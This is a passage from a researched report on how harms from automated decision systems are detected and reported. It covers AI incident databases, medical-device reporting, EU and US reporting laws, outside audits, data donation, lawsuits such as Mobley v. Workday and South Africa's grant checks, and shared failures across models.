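Organisations that automate the same kind of decision often make the same mistakes, so a fault that is new to one may already be on record elsewhere. Michigan and Australia, for example, both made the mistake of averaging people's wages. An *incident database* is a catalogue of events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, usually based on news stories or on reports that companies must file. Some are open to the public. Their main weakness is that they include only failures that somebody has already recognised.

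### How an event becomes an entry

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) describes starting work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because AI, unlike aviation, had no shared record of its failures. Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article, court filing or social media post. An editor then applies the tests in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), which require a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, and harm or near harm. If the database already has an entry for the event, the editor adds the new source to it.

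One entry in the AI Incident Database can cover one victim or hundreds of thousands. Incident 57 covers Robodebt, which produced invalid debts for about 433,000 people, and has 39 articles attached. Incident 1477 covers a Florida couple whose puppy had gone missing. Scammers sent them an AI-generated picture of the puppy and asked for money for a vet.

Statistical evidence of a pattern may not count as an incident. In their 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to classify a study that reports a statistical disparity but no identifiable events under *issues*, a separate category for harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader practice, in which the database indexed harms spread over thousands of people even if nobody could observe them in an individual case.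 Under the 2026 guide, one well-documented loan refusal would qualify as an incident, but a careful analysis of 100,000 loan decisions might not. A search for patterns should therefore cover issues as well as incidents.

The database has a third category, the *variant*, for repeated failures. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines it as an incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as a known one. If editors recorded a variant for each family that HMRC wrongly flagged, the number of variants would show how often the fault recurred. But each variant needs its own documented event, and most of those families never spoke to a journalist.

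The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, launched its monitor in 2023. It uses software to find and classify news stories about AI harm, and each entry consists of one or more articles about the same event. The monitor also includes hazards, meaning events that could lead to harm. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) accepts submissions from the public and filters them, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). AIAAIC also covers automation that isn't AI.

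MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to sort entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity. When a failure appears in both, the two listings come from the same record. The OECD's entry for that failure may also be based on the same newspaper article.

### What the totals mean

By mid-November 2026, the numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,828. The OECD's monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in October. Neither figure measures how often AI harms people, because both depend on what newspapers print and what people or software look for.

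The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Atherton had seen stories about manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press for earlier ones. The same effort in another country might have produced a similar cluster. African countries, by contrast, accounted for about 4.2% of the database's incidents and 1.3% of the OECD's between February 2020 and July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*.

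The subject matter is just as uneven. Around half of the incidents in MIT's tracker now involve software that generates images, voices or video. Of the 148 incidents that Atherton lists, 27 are scams and 25 are attempts at political influence. Only eight concern public-sector power and civil rights, and five concern jobs, prices and profiling. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably underrepresents harms that unfold "as ordinary administration", which include wrong benefit decisions.

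### Whether any entry came before the exposure

The databases came too late to help detect three of the older failures. Computer Weekly connected the Horizon cases in 2009, about nine years before McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database. Newspapers were reporting many disputed Robodebt debts by January 2017, but the database opened to the public only in late 2020, a year after the government conceded in court. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is Incident 101. A chart by McGregor and colleagues shows slightly fewer than 100 incidents in November 2020, so the Dutch entry probably dates from around then or later. That would be at least three years after the National Ombudsman's report and a year after the official committee confirmed the bias.

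HMRC's Child Benefit checks are a fairer test, because the databases were well established by 2025. The OECD's entry, *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands*, lists four articles published between 26 and 28 October. By then, families had been telephoning HMRC since September, and HMRC had realised by mid-October that it had to act. More cases would hardly change this result, since an entry compiled from news articles can't predate the first article.

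A database could still reveal something new by bringing together failures that local newspapers may have covered separately, without knowing about the others. Atherton's list has separate entries for Waymo robotaxis that reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, into a flooded road in San Antonio, and into closed construction zones in Arizona and California. A reader who sees these together might well ask whether they share a cause. This works for robotaxis because local newspapers report a car on tram tracks, but they don't report a £30 overcharge.

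### Checking whether a fault has happened elsewhere

The databases are much more useful to someone who already suspects a fault. A welfare agency that planned to estimate people's fortnightly wages from annual totals could find Robodebt in a few minutes. From the attached articles, it could learn who was affected, what the courts said, and which claimants to check first. But a search that finds nothing is no evidence that a system is safe.

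Searching for the product, the vendor and the mechanism in plain words works best, because the databases' labels are unreliable. One annotator noted that Robodebt doesn't meet the definition of AI used by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, since it was probably a rules-based system. Robodebt is also labelled as not a public-sector deployment, although a government department ran it. A researcher who filtered for AI in the public sector could therefore miss one of the best-known examples.

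Entries also preserve early mistakes. The OECD's page on HMRC still lists headlines about 35,000 families, though HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. AI generated the page's explanation of why the case counts as an AI incident, and for one article it only inferred that an algorithm was involved. Database entries are useful for finding sources, but the facts have to come from those sources.

People can also use databases to learn what kinds of failure to expect. One of the AI Incident Database's classification schemes records what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault caused the harm, and whether each of these is known or only likely. The scheme is the basis for the database's checklists of risks for similar systems. But when Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, editors had applied it to only 188 of more than 750 incidents. News stories rarely explain the technical cause, so even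 a completed classification may be partly guesswork.

Companies know far more about the causes but have little reason to share them, because, as McGregor explains, a written record of harm is useful evidence for anyone who sues the company. Companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes. McGregor advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing their liability. This could get faults fixed sooner, but it would do nothing for the people already harmed. Fujitsu's private log of Horizon bugs shows the danger of only engineers knowing about a fault.

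### Reports about medical devices

A legal duty to report can overcome some of this reluctance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long collected reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Cohen, 2025) examined the reports on about 950 devices with AI or machine-learning functions that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the reporting system is not enough to assess whether these devices are safe and effective.

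Earlier research had already found very few reports about medical software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million reports about all devices from 2015 to 2019, of which only 215, or about one in 24,000, were under the product codes for software. The count includes software that is a medical device in its own right but not software inside a pump or a scanner, so it underestimates the total number of software problems.

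*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* studied AI devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Only 5.2% of them had any reported adverse events, and manufacturers had recalled 5.8%. Both figures were lower than for comparable devices without AI. We can't tell from the reports whether this is because AI devices are safer or because their failures are harder to recognise. More devices had recalls than had reported adverse events, so something else must have prompted at least some of the recalls.

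A system like MAUDE works best for devices that visibly break. If an infusion pump stops, a nurse notices and the manufacturer can take the pump apart. But when software misses a tumour on a scan, a radiologist who agreed with the software sees no error to report. If another doctor finds the tumour a year later, it may look like a fast-growing cancer rather than one the software missed.

Even when someone reports an AI error, the report's category can fail to show that AI was involved. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* classified reports using 27 top-level types of device problem. One type covers all software, including both ordinary programs and AI systems. A frozen screen and a model that underestimates illness in older women could both fall into that category.

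Missing fields, such as the software version or the patient's age, cause the same problems in incident reports as in complaint forms. Even a complete report about one patient can't reveal a fault that exists only as a difference between groups.

### What the law requires companies to report

Medical device makers are used to filing incident reports, unlike most other AI companies. Wei and Heim found that, as of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. China's rules also require companies to give users a way to report problems.

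#### The EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply *high-risk* systems, which include many systems used for hiring, credit and public benefits, to monitor how those systems perform for as long as they are in use. Article 73 requires the same companies to report serious incidents to a national authority, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act complain to the authority.

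Article 72 comes closest to requiring companies to look for dispersed harm, but it doesn't oblige them to publish what they find. The fundamental-rights part of Article 73 could also cover discrimination against thousands of people who each lost little, but the supplier would have to discover the discrimination first, often without the deployer's records. Article 85 lets affected people complain to the authority, but it doesn't set a number of complaints that would oblige the authority to investigate. The complaints must also be about breaches of the Act, and a person with an unexplained refusal letter can seldom tell whether there has been one.

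Under the Act as passed, all three articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for those used in areas such as hiring and credit. On that timetable, Articles 72 and 73 would apply to few systems in December 2026, but the delay wouldn't affect the right to complain. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents.

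#### American rules

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The state must also give the public a way to report them. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law limits that term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This limit excludes almost all dispersed harm. Benefits software usually falls outside the law too, because it isn't a frontier model.

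Reporting on automated vehicles started earlier, in 2021, when the US road-safety regulator ordered carmakers and robotaxi operators to report certain crashes that happen while automated driving or advanced driver assistance is switched on, or shortly after. But they don't have to report a fault that hasn't led to a crash, such as a car braking for the same shadow every morning.

None of these rules would have required a report about any single Robodebt debt. The invalid debts averaged about A$4,000, a lot for someone on benefits but not a catastrophe in the legal sense. McGregor notes that H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of AI incidents and set out a path to federal reporting that begins with voluntary reports.

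### Who should report, and to whom

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, lists the questions a reporting law has to settle: which events count, what to include, who must report, how quickly, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. Wei and Heim compared how nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and dams, have answered such questions. They found that a lot depends on whether a system is meant to help people learn from mistakes or to hold someone accountable. Few systems do both, because people are less willing to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them.

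The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but it has NASA run the main channel for confidential aviation safety reports. NASA has no power over airlines, can keep reporters anonymous, and can offer them some legal protection. Staff would probably trust a similar channel for reports about automated decisions more than one run by their own regulator. A Fujitsu engineer who knew about Horizon's bugs, or a lawyer who doubted Robodebt, could have used such a channel without first persuading their employer.

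It also helps to collect reports from several kinds of sources. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most of these reports come through one channel, but at least ten others contribute. AI failures will never be reported so completely, because they tend to be harder to notice than a collision with an animal. Pesticides are a closer comparison, because the harm is spread over farm workers and consumers who may not know what made them ill. Poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and state governments all pass on information about pesticides. CSET similarly proposes combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from the public.

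Somebody has to follow up on reported incidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. A similar body could explain why a benefits system failed, but it couldn't order the agency to repay people. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and accountability. This seems right for dispersed harm, because employees who know about a fault need protection, and people who lost money need a regulator with power over the deployer.

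### The case for a narrow duty

Gailmard and colleagues recommend that mandatory reporting at first cover only severe, narrowly defined events, leaving lesser harms to voluntary reports. They argue that a broad or vague duty discourages companies from participating and fills the system with poor data. Regulators also have few people to read the reports. The US AI Safety Institute, for instance, had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

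These are good reasons not to demand a report for every mistake. The benefits agency in the running example wrongly decides 4,000 cases a year, so it would have to file almost 80 reports a week. It couldn't do so anyway, because it doesn't know which decisions were wrong.

But a severity threshold applied to each person will never catch this agency, even if it harms 4,000 people a year for a decade. All of its errors would fall into the voluntary tier, where the agency has little reason to report them and most of the victims don't know there is anything to report. Similarly, a £30 overcharge to 100,000 customers adds up to £3 million without being a serious incident for any of them.

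A better rule would apply the threshold to the fault, for example by requiring deployers to report any fault that has affected more than 500 people, however little each of them lost. This wouldn't flood the regulator, because each fault would need only one filing. In July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, and under this rule Discord would have filed a single report.

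This rule applies only once the deployer knows about the fault, which gives a cynical deployer a reason not to look. Legislators could address this by also requiring a short quarterly filing that states how many decisions the system made, how many of them someone checked against ground truth, and how many of those were wrong, with separate figures for the main subgroups. A deployer that checked nothing would have to say so. Michigan's agency would have reported thousands of automatic fraud findings in 2014 and probably no checks, so a regulator would have known where to look without any complaints.

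## Finding the pattern from outside the organisation

Few deployers publish their error rates, so outsiders usually have to find a pattern themselves. The easiest way is to compare cases with other people who used the same system. Suing is the hardest way and can take years, but it may force the deployer to hand over its records.

### Comparing notes

Anyone can find some faults by trying a system more than once and comparing the results. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to select white faces over Black ones. They posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other to see which one the preview showed. Hong Shen and colleagues call this kind of testing *everyday algorithm auditing*. According to Dai and colleagues, it draws on users' cultural backgrounds and their knowledge of the situations in which they use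 a product.

The posts showed that the software sometimes chose the white face, but not how often, because people mostly shared the striking results. Twitter later tested the software on random pairs of faces and found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people. This bias was much smaller than the posts had suggested, but Twitter still stopped cropping photographs this way.

Someone refused a benefit can't test the system by submitting the same claim twice. To find a pattern, they need to meet others in the same position, as subpostmasters did through the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, or find an adviser who sees many cases. Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, collects cases from welfare advisers through its Early Warning System. It also represented one of four single mothers who challenged a fault in Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people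 of working age. The software counted wages by the date the employer paid them. If payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, the software could count two months' wages in one month and none in the next. The women's benefits fluctuated, and they lost money overall.

In June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted irrationally by not fixing this. Four cases were enough because the same rule applied to everyone with such a payday. But those cases couldn't show how many people were affected, and neither could an adviser who meets only the people who ask for help.

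### Asking for records

Anyone can send a freedom of information request to a British public body, usually for free. In 2024 the campaign group Big Brother Watch used such requests to get results for an automated system that chose housing benefit claims for review. In a pilot, 64% of the claims the system flagged were wrong. In the three years after the rollout, the share was 37%, 37% and 34%. The Guardian reported that officials had needlessly investigated more than 200,000 people.

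The system was therefore only a little over half as accurate as the pilot had suggested. It may still have been better than choosing claims at random, depending on how many unflagged claims were wrong. An agency can also withhold the most useful details. Later that year the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal analysis of a model that vetted Universal Credit claims. It showed that the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, but the department had blacked out the names of those groups.

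Freedom of information laws rarely cover private companies, but in Britain and the EU people can ask any organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, and hundreds can pool their copies. Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford did this with 258 British Uber drivers, who shared records of 1.5 million trips. In a 2025 study, they found that after Uber introduced a new pricing system in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29% and drivers' pay fell. Uber said it did not recognise the figures.

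A driver who looked only at their own earnings might have blamed a slow month or the wrong part of town. The pooled records make those explanations much less likely, but they can't prove that the pricing system caused the whole change, because other things changed at the same time. The drivers also volunteered their records, and those whose pay had risen had less reason to do so.

### Donating data

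Volunteers can also install software that records what a system shows them. In 2020, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, released RegretsReporter, an extension that let people report YouTube videos they wished they hadn't watched. Of 37,380 volunteers, 1,662 sent a total of 3,362 reports. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos.

In 2018 a YouTube executive said that recommendations drove about 70% of viewing time. By that measure, recommended videos were hardly over-represented among the regrets. However, Mozilla also found that people were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. The conclusion depends heavily on the reference population, and YouTube has far better data than Mozilla for choosing one.

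Mozilla's second study, in 2022, addressed a narrower question more convincingly. The extension gave 22,722 volunteers a button for rejecting videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each of four groups and nothing for a control group. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube kept recommending similar videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%. The volunteers may not have been typical YouTube users, but random assignment made the groups alike, so Mozilla could attribute the differences to the feedback. YouTube replied that its controls aren't meant to filter out whole topics.

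FairFare is a similar tool for ride-hailing drivers. Dana Calacci and colleagues built it with a drivers' union in Colorado to estimate how much of each fare the companies keep. Over 18 months, 45 drivers shared data on more than 76,000 trips. Union organisers said this helped them win a state law that makes the companies disclose more. The data are enough to measure a company's cut of these drivers' fares, but a sample of 45 drivers, all in touch with a union, is weak evidence about whether the company treats some drivers worse than others.

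Companies can shut down such projects. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had been sharing the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said the project broke its terms and put users' privacy at risk.

### Matched tests

In a matched test, investigators send a system two applications that differ in only one feature and compare the results. This can reveal unfairness that no individual applicant can see, and it doesn't require volunteers.

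The number of applications needed depends on how predictable the system is. If an insurer's website always gives the same quote for the same details, one pair of applications that differ in a single detail is strong evidence that the detail affects the price. Alessandro Fabris and colleagues (2021) collected car insurance quotes in Italy for invented drivers who differed in details such as birthplace. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos would have paid €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan.

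Employers are much less predictable. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Employers contacted roughly 25% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names. An investigator would need about 7,000 applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. But the test couldn't show whether software or a recruiter had rejected an application.

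Testing can also put investigators at legal risk. Many websites' terms forbid fake accounts. In a case brought by researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination, an American federal court ruled in 2020 that breaking such terms isn't a crime under the main federal law against hacking. The company can still close the accounts or sue. Testing a benefits agency this way is riskier, because a false claim may be fraud.

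### Suing for the records

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. This process, called *discovery*, can give one claimant access to records about thousands of people.

A lawsuit exposed a systemic failure in Idaho, where the state had cut Medicaid support for adults with developmental disabilities. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of several of them and asked how the state had calculated their budgets. The state said its formula was a trade secret, but the court made it disclose the formula. The state had thrown away about two-thirds of the records it had meant to base the formula on, because they contained errors or made no sense. None of the claimants could have discovered this from their own budget letters. In 2016 the court ruled that the cuts violated their constitutional rights.

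#### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. He sued Workday in February 2023. The suit alleges that the software disproportionately harms Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications.

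A hundred rejections in a row is, by itself, weak evidence of age discrimination. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. But someone who applies for competitive jobs and has a 2% chance each time would have a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. To show age discrimination, Mobley needs to know how the software treated older and younger applicants with similar qualifications.

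In May 2025 the court in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* allowed Mobley to contact other applicants and invite them to join the age discrimination claim. The court reasoned that they shared a complaint about Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. More than 15,000 people have joined. Applicants couldn't know which employers had switched on the AI features, and Workday objected to showing them a list of all its customers. HR Dive reports that Workday had to give a list of employers that used the features to an outside administrator, who would check which applicants were eligible.

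The plaintiffs have had more trouble getting the hiring records. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday didn't have to produce its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that the court found Workday lacked the necessary control over the data because its contracts make it the customers' property. The plaintiffs therefore have to seek it from the employers. But in a January order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin had criticised their lawyers' "troubling delays". The lawyers had received a customer list from Workday in October and still hadn't subpoenaed any third party.

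The magistrate judge also refused to make Workday hand over data from its own bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that the court found the data protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated it. If other courts agree, companies will have a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers, and litigation will become less useful for finding systemic failures.

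Workday now cites the lack of evidence in its defence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings from 10 November. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people there is "no evidence" that its AI features assessed them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data from discovery doesn't include it. Workday also says it made none of the hiring decisions, and that each customer chooses which features to use and how to configure them.

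Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is little evidence of whether the features discriminate, because most job applications fail at any employer, and people who got the job are unlikely to have joined the suit. A better test would be whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones at employers that had enabled the features than at those that hadn't.

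No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. The judge earlier rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the claim that its tools have a discriminatory effect proceed. In June 2026 she also let claims under California's employment law proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The plaintiffs have asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, and Workday has asked to break up the existing group suing over age discrimination. The court is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

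People have to sign up to join the age claim, and someone who doesn't know that Workday's software assessed them has no reason to. Judge Lin wrote in January that the case could involve hundreds of millions of people. The age claim covers fewer, but even if only ten million were eligible, the 15,000 who have joined would be 0.15% of them.

#### Health insurers

Patients have also sued the American insurers UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana over automated denials of care. The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors, that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and that those who do get more than 90% of the denials reversed. The plaintiffs call this a 90% error rate, but it shows almost nothing about the denials that nobody appealed, so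 they need UnitedHealth's records to assess those.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the patients' claims but allowed those for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth had said in its policy documents that clinical staff would make the decisions. The patients could therefore win by showing that software made the decisions instead, without establishing how accurate it was.

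The Cigna suit followed a 2023 report by the news organisation ProPublica that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says the system is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment and doesn't use AI. Judges allowed parts of the Cigna and Humana suits to continue in 2025.

Any of these companies could settle before the evidence becomes public. A settlement may compensate the people who sued while keeping the records from everyone else. If the Post Office had settled before the Horizon trial, Fujitsu's error log might still be secret.

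### South Africa's social relief grants

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults with little or no income. Each month, the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) asks banks whether more than R624 came into an applicant's accounts. Buhle Sibya lost the grant in January 2023 because the bank check had found additional income. Sibya told the High Court in Pretoria that the only income had been R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

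In 2023, the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants brought a case that included 79 testimonies, according to *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* (May, 2026). Individual applicants had little information about the system's decisions. Context reports that the system rejected a street vendor in Soweto more than half a dozen times with the message "means income source identified". Together, the testimonies showed that the system's income check treated any deposit as income, including gifts and money people were holding for someone else.

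SASSA's process for looking into complaints couldn't find this fault. A SASSA manager told May that IT staff would ask the bank whether the program had made a mistake, and that mistakes were unlikely because it only adds up deposits. The program probably did add them up correctly. The fault was in treating the total as income, which checking the addition again wouldn't reveal.

Appeals had the same problem. Sowetan's *Nearly half of R370 SRD grant recipients not paid regularly* (2025) reports that SASSA's system rejected 98% of appeals in 2023/24. Applicants couldn't submit new evidence, so an appeal mostly repeated the automated check and got the same result. Sibya couldn't have used an appeal to explain the burial money. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers later called the rejection rate a "massive red flag".

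The testimonies couldn't show how many people had wrongly lost the grant. For that, the claimants relied partly on a university research unit's 2021 estimate that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%, were wrongly rejected. But the unit inferred this from how old the government's unemployment data was and how often people change jobs, and the estimate predates the later rules. The Institute for Economic Justice also cites a survey of 900 excluded people, which found that most of the exclusions were wrong. Because the survey covered only excluded people, it can't give an error rate for all applicants.

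In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled for the claimants in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). He held that "income" means money received regularly from work or investments, so a one-off payment doesn't count. He also declared the bank checks unconstitutional. The government had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow, but it defended the checks as the most reliable way to stop payments to people who don't qualify. It said not counting gifts and loans as income could cost up to R60 billion a year.

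The government appealed, which suspended the ruling. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury said that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered would cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). Three months later, the Supreme Court of Appeal still hadn't given its decision (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). SASSA has contracted six banks to run checks until July 2027, and the checks now cover other grants too, including those for children and old people. If the banks count deposits the same way for those grants, the fault will spread to them while the courts are still deciding whether it is unlawful.

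### Failures that no single deployer can see

Suppose three employers use independent systems, and each wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. All three will reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of good applicants, or 100 in every 100,000. If the employers all use the same model with the same settings, all three will reject the same 10,000.

Even a small shared weakness can greatly increase the number of people who are wrongly rejected everywhere. Suppose none of the three systems can read a CV layout that 2% of applicants use, and their other mistakes are independent. Each system still wrongly rejects 10% of applicants, but about 2,050 people in 100,000 are wrongly rejected by all three employers, 20 times as many as before. No employer could discover this by auditing its own decisions, because its error rate would be 10% in all of these examples.

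Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked for shared failures in commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, they found that all the available systems failed on the same item more often than they would if their errors were independent. When one company improved its system, the gains were mostly on items that a competitor already got right. In systems for diagnosing skin conditions, they also found racial disparities in shared failures that did not appear in human diagnoses.

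Some overlap is unavoidable, since any system will struggle with a blurred photograph. The tests also mostly covered tasks such as recognising emotions in faces, so they don't show how often lenders or employers wrongly reject the same person.

Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models using public test results and a CV-screening task. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. An employer that switches to a better model from another vendor may therefore reject many of the same people.

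To find shared failures, someone has to compare the same person's results from several deployers. Applicants know who rejected them, so a union or job centre could collect their results. Investigators can also send the same test CV to employers that use different vendors. A vendor could compare results across its own customers much more easily if its contracts allowed it to use their data.

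## Confirming the fault and finding everyone it affected

A signal from complaints, an audit or a lawsuit shows where a fault might be. The deployer still has to find out whether the fault is real, decide what to do in the meantime, and trace the people it has already harmed. Drug regulators have similar tasks, and the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) divides the work into six steps.

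| Step | For a drug | For an automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices a possible link between a drug and an illness | Complaints, an audit or an outsider point to a possible fault |
| Validation | Staff check whether the evidence justifies further work | Staff remove duplicates, read the complaints and rerun a few cases |
| Confirmation | A designated expert or national regulator decides within 30 days whether the EU's drug safety committee should look at it | Someone outside the team that runs the system decides whether to open an investigation |
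| Prioritisation | The committee decides how urgent the matter is | The deployer estimates how many people are at risk and whether to pause |
| Assessment | An appointed expert weighs all the evidence | Investigators find the cause and measure the error rate |
| Action | The committee recommends a new warning, for example, or a suspension | The deployer fixes the system and looks for past victims |

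Confirming a signal means only that it deserves a proper investigation. The assessment that follows determines whether the drug is to blame. The agency expects every organisation to record its decisions, with dates and reasons. If a deployer records why it rejected a signal, whoever receives the next similar complaint can look up the reason.

### Testing the suspected fault

The agency starts with the number of cases left after staff remove duplicates. It also tells staff to search for cases under related terms, since doctors may report different stages of one illness under different names. At the benefits agency in the running example, complaints about "wrong income" and "sudden debt" could have the same cause.

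A doctor can test a suspected drug reaction by stopping the drug to see whether the symptoms fade, and sometimes by giving it again to see whether they return. Investigators can test software more cleanly, because they can run the same case twice and change only one thing.

Investigators should first replay some of the disputed cases using the logged inputs. If the system gives the same answer again, the result didn't come from a clerk's later edit. If the answer changes, someone may have altered the software or the data, or the system may be partly random, as chatbots are. If it is random, investigators need to run each case many times. A replay can't show that an answer is wrong, though. South Africa's grant system, for example, would have added up the same bank deposits correctly every time, so someone still has to work out the right answer independently.

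Next, they can vary one input. The benefits software in the example reads fortnightly wages as weekly ones, so they could take a claimant who earns £600 a fortnight and enter the same pay as £300 a week. The entitlement should stay the same. If it rises, they have found the fault. This test works less well for a model that has learned from past cases. Changing an applicant's nationality may have no effect if the model can infer it from their birthplace, so finding no change doesn't rule out a fault.

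To help date the fault, investigators can run 1,000 old cases through the software from before and after an update, then read the ones where the answers differ. If both versions make the same mistake, the fault existed before the update and had already harmed some people.

Finally, investigators should work out what they would expect to see if something else had caused the errors. If one employer had sent in wrong wage figures, the errors would be concentrated among its staff and would disappear once someone corrected the figures. A software fault would affect people with fortnightly pay at every employer. When the agency calls a signal "refuted", it means only that nobody can establish a causal link at that time. A deployer should likewise keep the file, in case later complaints supply the missing evidence.

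### When to pause the system

The European Medicines Agency allows protective measures before an assessment is complete. Among the things it weighs are how severe and reversible the harm is, what happens to patients who stop the treatment, and whether they have an alternative. A deployer can make a similar comparison by pausing if

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the fault is real, *H* is the harm that a real fault adds each week, and *C* is the weekly cost of the pause. If the alarm turns out to be false, the deployer has spent *C* a week for nothing.

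The benefits agency makes about 3,850 decisions a week, of which about 192 concern claimants with fortnightly pay. If the fault is real, about 77 of those 192 are wrong. Assume that deciding a case by hand costs an extra £30 and that staff get it right, and that the agency will eventually repay everyone but each wrong decision does £150 of lasting damage through late fees, borrowing and worry.

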